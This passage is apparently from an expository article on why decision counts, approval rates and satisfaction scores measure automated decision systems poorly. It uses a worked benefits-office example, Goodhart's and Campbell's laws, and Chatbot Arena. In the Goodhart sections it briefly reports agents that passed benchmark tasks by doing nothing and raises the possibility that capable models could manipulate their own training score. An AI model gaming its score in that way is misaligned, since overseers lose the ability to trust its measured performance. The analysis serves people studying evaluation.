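# Decision counts, approval rates and satisfaction scores as measures of automated decision-making systems

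## What the three numbers record and what a valid measure requires

Automated decision-making systems are computer programs that decide cases a clerk, assessor or adviser would otherwise handle. Some follow fixed rules, while others use statistical models or language models, which learn patterns from large numbers of past examples. Organisations use these systems to grant or refuse benefits and loans, review medical claims, answer customers' questions, write computer code and give advice. The organisations that run, buy or sell them want to know whether they work, and usually have three kinds of number available: how many decisions the system makes, how often those decisions are approvals (or win a reviewer's approval), and how satisfied users say they are. All three are easy to collect, because ordinary record-keeping supplies the first two and a one-question survey supplies the third.

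Decision quality is how far decisions are correct under the rules, or lead to the outcomes the system exists to produce. It is harder to measure than decision counts, approval rates or satisfaction scores, because someone has to reopen the file and work out the correct answer, or wait two years to see whether the borrower repaid. Organisations therefore tend to use the three easier numbers as substitutes. Whether that is reasonable depends first on what each number records.

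A decision count is the number of cases that an organisation records a system as having handled, decided or resolved in a period. Klarna, a payments company, published a well-known example in February 2024, when it claimed that a new chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's *Klarna*, a promotional page from the firm that supplied the underlying model, gives the first month's total as 2.3 million conversations. This total counts conversations, so it is the same whether a customer left with a refund or gave up.

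People use "approval rate" for three separate quantities. A grant rate is the share of applications or requests that the system approves, and its complement is the denial rate. If a lender's software receives 100 loan applications and offers loans to 60 of the applicants, its grant rate is 60%. A reviewer acceptance rate is the share of the system's outputs that a human reviewer lets stand. If a manager reviews 100 expense claims that software has decided and changes five of the decisions, the reviewer acceptance rate is 95%. People also use the phrase for the share of users who approve, as when 80 of every 100 people who rate a chatbot's answer press the thumbs-up button. These rates can differ widely for the same system. A fraud filter that blocks nearly every payment it examines has a grant rate near zero, but its reviewer acceptance rate is near 100% if reviewers agree with nearly every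 block.

A satisfaction score summarizes what users say about their experience in surveys, star ratings or thumbs up and down. For example, a phone company might text callers to ask for a rating from one to five stars and report an average of 4.3. The share of users who approve is also a satisfaction score. According to OpenAI's page, Klarna's assistant matches human agents on customer satisfaction.

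The meaning of an approval rate depends on the comparison behind it. Upstart, an American company whose AI model assesses loan applicants for banks and credit unions, claims in its *2025 Access to Credit Report* that the model approves 41% more applicants than a traditional model with seven inputs. The company simulated both models' decisions on everyone who applied through its platform in 2025, after adjusting the traditional model to a similar level of risk. Upstart ran this test itself and built the traditional model it used for comparison. Still, the 41% is meaningful because of the risk adjustment, since a lender can always approve more people by accepting worse risks. In a February 2026 results release, Upstart also said that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, a figure that measures volume and would be the same if the loans were bad.

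### One thousand applications and three systems

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications, 700 of them eligible. System A is accurate and grants 680 of the eligible applications and 20 of the ineligible ones. System B grants 70% of applications at random. System C grants all of them. Suppose 90% of the people who get the benefit say they are satisfied, as do 30% of those who don't. The figures for B are averages over many random draws.

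| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, granted | 680 | 490 | 700 |
| Eligible, refused | 20 | 210 | 0 |
| Ineligible, granted | 20 | 210 | 300 |
| Ineligible, refused | 280 | 90 | 0 |
| Decision count | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Grant rate | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Satisfied users | 72% | 72% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 96% | 58% | 70% |

A and B have the same decision count, approval rate and satisfaction score, although A is right 96% of the time and B 58%. C has a higher approval rate and satisfaction score than A, but it wrongly approves all 300 people who do not qualify.

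If g is the share of applications granted, the share of satisfied users is 0.9g + 0.3(1 − g), which simplifies to 0.3 + 0.6g. Anyone who knows the grant rate can therefore calculate the satisfaction score, so the survey adds no information. The grant rate does not determine accuracy. If x of the 700 grants go to eligible people, the number of correct decisions is 2x − 400, and x can be anything from 400 to 700. A grant rate of 70%, which exactly matches the true share of eligible applicants, is thus compatible with any accuracy between 40% and 100%.

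The satisfaction result depends on the assumption that only the outcome affects satisfaction. People who get the money are equally happy, and people who are refused equally unhappy, whether or not the decision was right. Suppose instead that only 10% of eligible people who are refused say they are satisfied, perhaps because they know the rules and can see the mistake, while the figure for ineligible people who are refused stays at 30%. A now scores 71.6% and B 67.8%. This is the right order, but A and B differ by 38 points in accuracy and by less than four in satisfaction, which a small survey could easily miss. C still scores 90%. The example does not show how closely real satisfaction follows outcomes, which is an empirical question.

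Using accuracy as the measure also assumes that a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant are equally bad. C refuses nobody who qualifies, whereas A refuses 20 people who do but avoids 280 of C's wrongful grants. An office that thought one wrongful refusal worse than 14 wrongful grants would prefer C, and for emergency food aid that view might be defensible. It would, however, be a judgement about how bad each error is, and C's satisfaction score of 90% does not support it.

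Something close to C has occurred in practice. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular tests for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

### Proxies, reliability and validity

The last row of the table requires ground truth, the correct answer to each case, established independently of the system being judged. Offices don't always have it, and those that don't must use a proxy, a quantity that is cheaper or quicker to observe than the one that matters. Ground truth can also be wrong, since people and software produce it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how one automated tool for scoring toxic language became the accepted standard for what counts as toxic, despite known biases.

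*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought to computing the vocabulary that social scientists have long used for proxies. A construct is something that researchers can't observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care, and have to infer from things they can observe. One of the paper's examples is American programmes that give extra help to patients with complex health problems. Many of the models that pick the patients use the cost of care, which is on file, as a proxy for the need for care. But cost also depends on how easily a patient can get to a doctor, so two equally sick people with different access to care can have very different costs.

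Choosing a proxy comes after defining what it is meant to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels: the loose background concept, a precise version of it, the instrument, and the resulting measurements. They argue that machine learning researchers tend to jump from the first to the third. For the benefits office, the loose concept might be "good decisions", and a precise version might be "grants exactly when the rules entitle the applicant". A satisfaction survey is an instrument. An office that starts with the survey skips the step where it would have noticed that the precise version doesn't include how anyone feels.

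A measure can fail in two ways. The first is by being unreliable, which means it gives different answers when the thing it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. They also discuss the system that runs Universal Credit, a British benefit. According to Human Rights Watch, the system totalled a claimant's earnings over a month that began on the date of the claim, so two monthly pay packets could fall in the same period and make the claimant look twice as well paid. The developers might have found the fault if they had tested the same earnings with different starting dates and seen the results change.

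*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, matches random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with height. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, however, men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, so averaging many profiles does not remove the error. Similarly, a million survey responses give a very precise figure for how people feel about the decisions they received, but if those feelings depend on the outcome rather than on whether the decision was correct, the figure does not measure correctness. Agreement between reviewers does not establish validity either, because, as Caban points out, raters who all see the same distorted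 material can agree perfectly and all be misled.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what people take it to measure. Researchers usually gather several kinds of evidence for it because they cannot measure it directly.

Content evidence concerns whether a measure covers everything that matters about the construct and leaves out what does not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists a danger on each side. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure covers only part of the construct. A decision count is a clear example because it covers only throughput. Construct-irrelevant variance, to which satisfaction scores are plainly open, means that something extraneous affects the score, as when an AI tool's fluent or wordy prose earns higher marks for the same substance.

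Criterion evidence comes from comparing a measure with a standard that people already have reason to trust. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) divides it into predictive evidence, which uses later outcomes, and concurrent evidence, which uses another validated assessment under the same conditions. A lender can check its decisions against repayment. A benefits office can draw 100 decided files at random and have experienced staff decide them afresh. This check would find about four errors in A's files and about 42 in B's, which is enough to distinguish two systems that decision counts, approval rates and satisfaction scores could not.

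Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and it is easy to read too much into it. Across A, B and C, the grant rate and the satisfaction score always rise and fall together. An office without ground truth might take each as confirmation of the other, when both reflect generosity. Jacobs and Wallach give the same warning about software that predicts reoffending. A score that treats arrests as crimes will probably agree with other scores that do the same, which hides their shared flaw.

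Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not follow things distinct from its construct. A measure of correct decisions should not rise merely because the system has become more lenient, but satisfaction in the example does. In the health care case, only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black, which was hard to reconcile with known racial differences in health in the United States. That mismatch led researchers to the problem with costs.

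Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree, so a measure does not simply pass or fail. Many measures have no evidence for or against their validity. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models, in which slightly less than half had no reported validation of the construct.

### Monitoring, choosing, and paying or training

Testing specialists once sorted validity into separate content, criterion and construct types. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick called this division fragmented and incomplete, and argued for a single concept that also includes the consequences of using a score. The professional standards for testing in the United States now tie validity to a particular interpretation for a particular use, a definition that Shepard (2016) defends. Critics reply that this definition conflates what a score means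 with whether anyone should act on it. Whether both questions count as validity matters little for judging decision systems, because a buyer has to answer both anyway. Nobody can certify a satisfaction score as valid in general, because it may be good enough for one use and useless for another.

The least demanding use of these numbers is monitoring one system over time. A constant bias does no harm here, since only changes matter. A sudden change is a good reason to investigate. For example, if a fault turned system A into system C overnight, the grant rate would jump from 70% to 100%. But if the fault turned A into B, none of the three numbers would change, so stable numbers are weak evidence that the system is working well.

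A measure used to choose between systems must meet a stricter requirement: any bias in it has to be the same for each system. Differences in case mix, the composition of the cases a system receives, are often enough to make the bias differ. If system A were moved to a town where only half the applicants qualify, and made mistakes at the same rates as before, its grant rate would fall to about 52% and its satisfaction score to about 61%, while its accuracy would fall only from 96% to about 95%. A buyer comparing the two towns' satisfaction scores would conclude that the second town had bought a worse product.

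A measure must meet the strictest requirement when it determines what a supplier earns, or when developers train a system to raise it. The number must then keep tracking quality even as people deliberately try to increase it, and often it does not (Goodhart's law). If system A's supplier earns a fee for each satisfied user, turning A into C raises the number of satisfied users from 720 to 900 and the supplier's income by a quarter. Training can produce the same kind of change without a financial motive, because the procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scores higher. Salaudeen and colleagues compare further training on a poor measure to "teaching to the test".

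Further along this scale, the number has to support a larger claim, and the damage is greater if the claim is false. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* holds that more ambitious claims require more support, and Salaudeen and colleagues likewise ask for stronger evidence as the gap widens between what someone measured and what they conclude. An accurate log is enough to support "The assistant held 2.3 million conversations", but "The assistant solved 2.3 million problems" needs much more evidence. Caban proposes minimum levels of agreement between raters that rise with the potential damage, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and fairness, and 0.80 where the score decides whether a system goes into use. The exact cut-offs are one author's proposal and cover only reliability.

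Other writers divide the uses differently. Solberg (1997), in *The 3 Faces of Performance-Measurement*, drew on work with clinicians in Minnesota to separate measurement for improvement, accountability and research, and observed that the results outsiders want rarely show how to improve the process behind them. Behn, in *Why Measure Performance?*, lists eight purposes that measurement serves for managers of public agencies, including budgeting, motivating staff and promoting the agency, and concludes that no single measure suits all eight. He also thinks that almost any performance measure will end up being used for evaluation, whatever the reason for collecting it. For example, an approval rate that engineers log to catch breakdowns can reappear a year later in a sales presentation or a supplier's contract, even if nobody has gathered further evidence about it.

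## The case for judging systems by volume, approval and satisfaction

Defenders of decision counts, approval rates and satisfaction scores can grant that none of these measures distinguishes system A from system B in the benefits office. But offices still have to act on the data they can get, and defenders give several reasons for thinking it sensible to act on these easily collected numbers. Each reason depends on a condition that only some systems meet.

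### The user as judge

The fullest defence of user opinion comes from the founders of Chatbot Arena, a public website, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. In the Latent Space podcast interview *In the Arena*, co-founder Wei-Lin Chiang recalled that his group had trained a chatbot and had no good way to show that it was better than anyone else's, so they decided to let the public judge.

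At the time, most tests of language models were fixed lists of questions with known answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) object that such questions don't allow open-ended conversation, that they leak into the training data for new models, and that nobody can establish a correct answer for many complex tasks. In the interview, Chiang gave the example of a request for help with an email. His co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos added that a fixed test can show that a model knows historical facts, but that a team could build 50 such tests and still not cover what people use the models for.

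Some requests have no correct answer apart from what the person wanted, which is a stronger claim than that ground truth is expensive. When someone asks for a birthday poem, the standard is what they wanted, and they are the best authority on that, so their vote is not an approximation of some correct poem.

The founders considered other judges. ZDNet Korea, summarizing Hind's *Gaming the Arena* (2025), a study of the site, reports that the group looked at using one model to grade another and found that it favoured long answers and handled mathematics badly. They also asked experts, but nearly all declined for lack of time, according to the co-founder Ion Stoica. Angelopoulos also defends using the public on principle. He argues that people without a doctorate can have opinions worth counting, and he thinks the world is turning against experts as the final judges of everything. LMArena, the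 company that grew out of the project, says that "everyone should have the ability to contribute to AI progress". It has a financial interest in this view, since its paid evaluation service was earning revenue at an annual rate of about $30 million within months of its launch, according to The Next Web (2026).

Still, these votes are better evidence than an ordinary satisfaction survey. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that voters learn the models' names only after voting, so reputation can't sway them, and that a large, changing public judges the same models over many months. A bank customer who rates the bank's chatbot knows whose chatbot it is and has nothing to compare it with.

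The founders also compared users' votes with experts' judgments. They gave Berkeley graduate students the answers from randomly chosen contests between GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model of the time, and one of two weaker models. The students judged the answers blind and looked up the facts. Users agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of contests, while the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

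Those percentages make individual votes look more reliable than they are, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the contests whoever was judging. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81% of users' votes and 89% of one expert's. If there were no ties, two people voting at random in those proportions would agree about 74% of the time (0.81 × 0.89 + 0.19 × 0.11). The users and that expert did no better, agreeing 73% of the time. The totals are more reliable. Users and both experts all preferred GPT-4-Turbo to each of its opponents by a wide margin, and a ranking needs only the totals, since careless votes tend to cancel out over the thousands that each model receives. However, the check doesn't show that users can rank two closely matched models correctly.

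The argument holds if users can recognise a good answer and if the people who vote resemble the people the system will serve. The second condition is doubtful even on the site. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 135,634 votes from 2025, found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. Angelopoulos doesn't claim otherwise: "We represent the people that come and vote." On the first condition, the study found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there", and users picked a winner for 79% of them even though the two answers were often nearly identical.

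A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a benefits claimant usually can't tell whether the office applied the right earnings rule. The claimant can tell whether the office's letter is clear, so the argument supports using satisfaction scores to judge the letter but not the decision.

### Being heard as part of the result

Research on procedural justice, which studies how people judge whether authorities reach decisions fairly, suggests that satisfaction depends on more than the outcome, the only factor considered in the worked example of the benefits office. In *Procedural Justice*, Thibaut and Walker (1975) describe staged laboratory disputes in which participants thought a verdict fairer when they had controlled the presentation of their own side, even if they lost.

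For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, then surveyed about half of them again a year later. People who thought officials had treated them fairly were more likely to regard the authorities as legitimate, and fair treatment mattered more than getting the result they wanted. Those who regarded the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less.

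On this view, an office has two reasons to ask applicants how they feel. First, people who accept a refusal as fair may be more willing to follow the rules afterwards. Second, a public body owes people a hearing and a reason they can understand, whatever it decides. Survey questions such as "Did you have a chance to correct the facts?" and "Do you know why we refused your claim?" directly measure whether it has met part of this duty. An expert reviewing the file could check the decision but couldn't tell whether the applicant had understood it.

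The practical reason, that fair treatment makes people more likely to comply, has weaker support than its popularity suggests. *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2017) reviewed the research and concluded that it had not established a causal link. People inclined to obey the law may also be inclined to think well of the police. This criticism doesn't affect the second reason, which doesn't depend on what applicants do afterwards.

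Another experiment shows why defenders take these feelings seriously and how a system could exploit them. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, had students work towards a target set by the experimenter. Some students could give their opinion before the target was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as the fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who had no say did. People evidently value being heard for its own sake. An office could therefore improve its scores by adding a comment box that nobody reads, or by having a language model write a considerate letter giving a reason that played no part in the decision.

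Satisfaction therefore counts as part of the goal only if people are really heard and given the true reason for the decision. The office has to check both by means other than the survey. The survey also has to ask about treatment separately from the outcome, and report the answers of people who were refused separately from everyone else's. Otherwise system C, which grants everything, will appear to give people the best hearing.

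### Acting before the truth is known

A lender that makes a five-year loan may wait years to learn whether the loan was sound, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Managers and regulators can't wait that long. If a software fault doubles the number of refusals on Monday, the approval rate shows it on Tuesday, and the lender can stop the system before it sends another thousand wrong letters.

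Volume can also matter in itself. Suppose a benefits office has 40,000 undecided claims, receives 1,000 more each day and decides 900. A new claimant waits about 44 days, and the wait is growing. A system that decided 1,400 a day would clear the backlog in 100 days. For someone with rent due, a slightly less reliable decision tomorrow may be worth more than a correct one in six weeks, so a decision count gives useful information about speed that an accuracy rate leaves out.

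English hospitals provide some evidence that managing by such numbers can work. In the early 2000s the government set maximum waiting times for treatment and put managers' jobs at risk if their hospitals missed them, while Scotland took a gentler approach. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared the two countries and found that waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland, without apparent harm to the other aspects of care it examined. This is close to the best case for managing by numbers, because the targets directly measured what the government wanted to reduce. A target for the number of claims decided would be a less direct measure of what a claims system is meant to achieve.

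Counts and rates are also easy for an outsider to check. Anyone with the decision log can verify a regulator's claim that a company's grant rate fell from 70% to 40% in a week, whereas the company could dispute the judgement of a review panel that found its decisions poor. Porter (1995), in *Trust in Numbers*, argues that officials have often turned to strict quantitative rules because outsiders distrusted their judgement. Such rules would understandably appeal to a regulator facing a large software company.

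This works only if someone other than the operator defines what counts as a case and a decision and keeps those definitions fixed. The number should also prompt an investigation rather than replace one, because some serious faults don't change the grant rate.

### Paying for output

Economists also make an argument about contracts. A buyer usually can't observe how much care a supplier takes. A buyer who pays for effort, by the hour or through a flat licence fee, pays the same whether or not the work gets done. Paying for output gives the supplier a reason to do it.

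Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, as it moved its fitters from hourly wages to payment per windscreen. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the gain came from the same people working faster, and the rest largely from the company attracting and keeping faster workers. Payment per windscreen could encourage fitters to rush, but they had to replace any windscreen they fitted badly, unpaid. The company could enforce this because a badly fitted windscreen leaks or breaks, the customer complains, and the company knew who had fitted it.

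The same reasoning applies to a supplier of automated decisions. Suppose that handling a case carefully costs the supplier an extra c and cuts the error rate from e₁ to e₀. The buyer checks a random share q of the decisions and charges a penalty P for each error it finds. Care then saves the supplier qP(e₁ − e₀) per case on average, so it is worthwhile when

qP(e₁ − e₀) > c.

If system A has an error rate of 4%, system B has one of 42%, and A costs the supplier £2 more per case, a buyer that checks 5% of decisions has to charge more than about £105 for each error it finds to make A the more profitable choice. A buyer that checks only 1% has to charge more than about £526. The fee per decision doesn't affect these amounts. For a given number of cases, a supplier that earns £50 a decision has no more financial reason to be careful than one that earns £5, and without a penalty neither has any.

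Payment by output can work better than payment for effort when the output is hard to fake and errors come back to the supplier at a high enough cost. Windscreen work meets this condition with almost no checking by the buyer. Decisions about people often don't, because someone who is wrongly refused may give up rather than challenge the decision. The buyer must then look for errors, which matters in arrangements such as Medicare's, where private companies that review treatment requests earn a share of the spending they prevent. The contracting argument therefore holds only if the buyer can find out which decisions were correct, though a small sample of cases is enough.

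### What would replace them?

Critics of the three numbers have to propose an alternative that costs no more, which is difficult. In Chatbot Arena's expert check, each contest took an expert three to five minutes. At that pace, judging the 240,000 contests that users had voted on by January 2024 would have taken 12,000 to 20,000 hours, or roughly six to ten years of full-time work for one person. Users voted in return for free access to the models. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, the site is imperfect, but doing the job perfectly would probably cost too much for a public benchmark.

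Human votes are too slow and expensive for some purposes. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image-generating models, describes such votes as the closest proxy to real users' satisfaction, but notes that developers can't wait for them each time they change a model. Chiang concedes that developers still need fixed tests to check those changes.

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students, and found that they deeply distrusted model rankings but still used them as a rough guide. The interviewees preferred rankings built from human votes to those built from fixed tests. When choosing a model, though, seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from other people. Eight interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that people who set rankings aside turn to word of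 mouth. Those recommendations come from a handful of people who know which model they are praising and keep no record of its failures.

An office that stopped using its grant rate and satisfaction survey could easily end up relying on the supplier's demonstration and a few memorable complaints. A satisfaction score doesn't measure correctness, but the manager still has to decide, on a deadline, whether to keep the system running. A critic who wants to change that decision needs to propose another measure, say what it would cost and who would carry it out, and show that it would lead to a better choice than a count from the log and a one-question survey.

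## The case against them: weak proxies and the effect of incentives

People often conflate two objections to decision counts, approval rates and satisfaction scores. The first is that these numbers never measured decision quality. The second is that even if a number did measure quality at first, it stops doing so once someone benefits from raising it.

The do-nothing agents in Caban's airline example illustrate the weak-proxy objection. They received credit without cheating because the test measured something other than booking flights.

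*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) describes a school experiment in Texarkana in which contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to how much each child's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. Campbell thought that under ordinary teaching such tests could be good indicators of what children know, but the payment scheme made this one a bad indicator.

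Weak proxies and manipulated measures need different remedies. An office whose satisfaction survey has nothing to do with accuracy needs another measure. But if its supplier is manipulating a good measure, the office has to change what it pays for or who collects the data, because the supplier would manipulate a new measure too. An office can find out which problem it has by comparing the measure with a sample of properly checked decisions before it ties any money to the measure, and again afterwards.

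### Choosing by a weak proxy

A buyer who can't test 20 systems properly might choose the one with the highest satisfaction score. The gain in quality depends on r, the correlation between score and quality across systems, which is 0 if they have no straight-line relation and 1 if they match perfectly. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. If score and quality follow a joint normal distribution (each is bell-shaped, and a straight line relates them), a system with a score of m has an expected quality of r × m. Let eₙ be the average value of the highest of n independent scores. The expected quality of the chosen system is then

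r × eₙ.

For 20 systems, eₙ is about 1.87, so a buyer who could observe quality directly would gain an average of 1.87 standard deviations over a random choice. With r = 0.3, a buyer who chooses by satisfaction score gains 0.3 × 1.87, or about 0.56. If the systems' accuracy averages 85% with a standard deviation of four points, the expected accuracy is 85% for a random choice, 87.2% for a choice by satisfaction score and 92.5% for a choice by direct observation. The system with the best score also has about a 28% chance of being worse than the average system.

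The buyer would do equally well by picking two of the 20 at random and finding out for certain which was more accurate, because the better of two is also, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Increasing the number of systems from 20 to 100 raises the winning score from 1.87 to 2.51, but raises the winner's expected quality only from 0.56 to 0.75.

These figures depend on the normality assumption, and the result can be much worse if it fails. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a simple model in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error. They find that choosing high scores does little harm when the errors are normal. But when very large errors are common enough (the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative among the highest scores. Decision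 counts could plausibly behave this way. If a log records every retry as a new decision, a system stuck in a loop may record 50 decisions for one case, and a buyer who picks the system with the highest count will pick the one with the worst fault.

### Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

The 20-system example leaves out how people respond to being measured, which was Campbell's concern. He stated two "pessimistic laws": the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

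His police example shows both effects. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rates, the share of crimes they had solved. An officer could improve the rate by not recording a complaint until someone had solved it, which distorted the statistic but did little other harm. Officers could also distort both the statistic and the judicial process by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

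Campbell also describes an employment office whose managers tried two measures much like those used for automated systems. When they rated staff by cases handled, interviews became quick and ineffective. When they rated staff by the number of people placed in jobs, staff concentrated on those who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". Such cases show that these distortions happen, but not how common or severe they are.

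The economist Charles Goodhart reached a similar conclusion from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most reliably. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked in a conference paper that year, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

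According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on an anonymous blog about central banking, Goodhart intended his remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The account adds that authorities who set a target also want to say they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. The same applies to an agency that has just spent a large sum on a decision system. The agency and its supplier both benefit from a good number, and neither has much reason to check how it was produced.

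### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that break the link between a proxy and its goal, and these often occur together. Campbell and Goodhart don't explain how the link breaks.

The 20 systems are a case of *regressional* Goodhart. If the proxy is quality plus noise, the system with the highest score is probably good, but probably also lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, calls it the easiest form to beat, because a buyer can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. In the example, that means multiplying each score by 0.3. The discount stops the buyer from expecting too much, but if every score is equally noisy, the ranking doesn't change and the buyer still chooses the same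 system.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Suppose the benefits office with 700 eligible applicants in 1,000 has tried only systems whose sole mistake is refusing people who qualify. A system that grants 55% of applications is right 85% of the time, and one that grants 65% is right 95% of the time. An analyst could reasonably conclude that a higher grant rate means better decisions. But once a system has granted all 700 eligible applications, every further grant is a mistake, which is why system C was right only 70% of the time.

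In *causal* Goodhart, an organisation breaks the link between a proxy and its goal by intervening on the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be longer and better, but choosing answers for their length yields longer ones that are no better. Likewise, an office might notice that its soundest refusals had long explanations, because careful assessors had more to explain. If it then required at least 400 words in every refusal letter, the software would produce 400 words, and length would no longer indicate care.

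Finally, *adversarial* Goodhart requires someone else with different aims. A supplier whose fee rises with the satisfaction score could send the survey only to people whose claims it has granted. In the earlier benefits office example, 90% of those people are satisfied, so this would raise system A's score from 72% to 90% without changing any decisions. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect when the incentive itself prompts the behaviour, after a story from colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras supposedly led people to breed them. The software can also be the adversary. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said the models it had studied were too weak to manipulate their score deliberately, but that more capable ones might.

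### Paying for one task out of several

Rewarding people on a measure can do harm even when the measure is accurate and nobody manipulates it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. It starts with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay might make teachers work harder, or it might make them stop teaching what the test leaves out, such as curiosity and clear writing.

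Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus for the measured part of a job is zero if the unmeasured part is essential and the worker will do some work without a bonus. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind financial risk and the measure is perfectly accurate. Suppose a software supplier will keep ten engineers on an office's claims system for a flat fee. They can work on throughput, which the office can measure, or on accuracy, which it can't. The supplier doesn't care how they divide their time, so it agrees to the office's request for five on each. If the office then adds a payment per decision, each engineer who moves from accuracy to throughput brings in more money at no extra cost, so all ten end up on throughput. If decisions that nobody has checked are worthless to the office, it is now paying more for a system that has no value to it, and it would have done better to pay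 nothing per decision.

Usually the tasks compete less completely. In the general version of the model, the best bonus for measured work has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The ratio in brackets is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces, which depends on how burdensome the worker finds different mixes of the two. If a unit of throughput is worth £10 and displaces half a unit of checking, and a unit of checking is worth £30, the expression is 10 − (0.5 × 30) = −5, and the office should pay no bonus for throughput. Noise in the measure makes the best bonus smaller but doesn't change its sign.

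The ratio can also be negative, when doing one task makes the other easier. For example, cleaning up an office's records might make the software both faster and more accurate. Then paying for throughput also encourages accuracy, and the office should pay more for throughput than it would if the tasks were unrelated. The model's argument against paying for throughput therefore applies only where increasing throughput makes accuracy harder to achieve.

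Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies that fits the model. The companies used their own employees rather than independent sales agents mainly where they found it hard to measure each person's sales. One remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom derive is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A benefits office could pay its supplier by volume, with a penalty for errors, and pay a separate team a flat salary to find the errors.

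### Raising the score and worsening the decisions

Medical researchers have studied how a proxy can mislead even when people have no competing tasks and act in good faith. Their trials often use a proxy called a surrogate end point. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe a well-known case in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. Patients with certain irregular heart rhythms were more likely to die of heart disease, and a drug that reduced those rhythms won approval. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

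Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the name "surrogate paradox" to cases where a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate is good for the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when a surrogate meets several of the formal criteria statisticians had proposed.

The same thing could happen with a benefits system. Suppose satisfied applicants are more willing to send in missing documents, so the office decides more of their claims correctly. A new system writes friendlier messages but skips a check of earnings records. The table gives invented results for 1,000 applicants under each system.

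| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Correct decisions among them | 450 (90%) | 600 (75%) |
| Dissatisfied applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Correct decisions among them | 350 (70%) | 100 (50%) |
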